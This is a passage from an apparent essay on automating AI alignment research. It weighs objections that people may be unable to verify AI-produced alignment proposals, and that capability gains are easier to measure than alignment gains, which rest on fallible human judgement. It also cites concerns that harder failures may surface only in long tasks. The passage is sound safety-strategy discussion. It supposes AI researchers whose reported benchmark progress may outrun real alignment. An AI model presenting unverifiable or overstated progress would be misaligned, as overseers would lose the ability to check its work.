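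Their second objection is hard to assess from the evidence so far, because neither study shows people recognising a correct solution to the whole problem. The objection also applies to research by humans. Without AI, people would still have to decide which proposals to trust, and would have fewer to choose from. The difference is that automated research could produce ideas much faster than people can check them.

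A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that automation would speed up the dangerous work of making AI more capable more than it would speed up alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure progress in capability by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces, but they can measure progress in alignment only by human judgement, which may be faulty. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but perhaps not from a failed attempt to align it. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern, since harder failures may appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make each experiment correspondingly longer.

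This is a good reason for developers not to count on automated alignment research keeping pace with capabilities research by itself. It is a weaker reason not to automate alignment research, because developers have strong incentives to automate capabilities research anyway. They could give alignment a larger share of the computing power, or hold back a more capable model until the alignment research on it has caught up. People would have to make both decisions while their AI researchers were reporting steady improvement on every benchmark they had.
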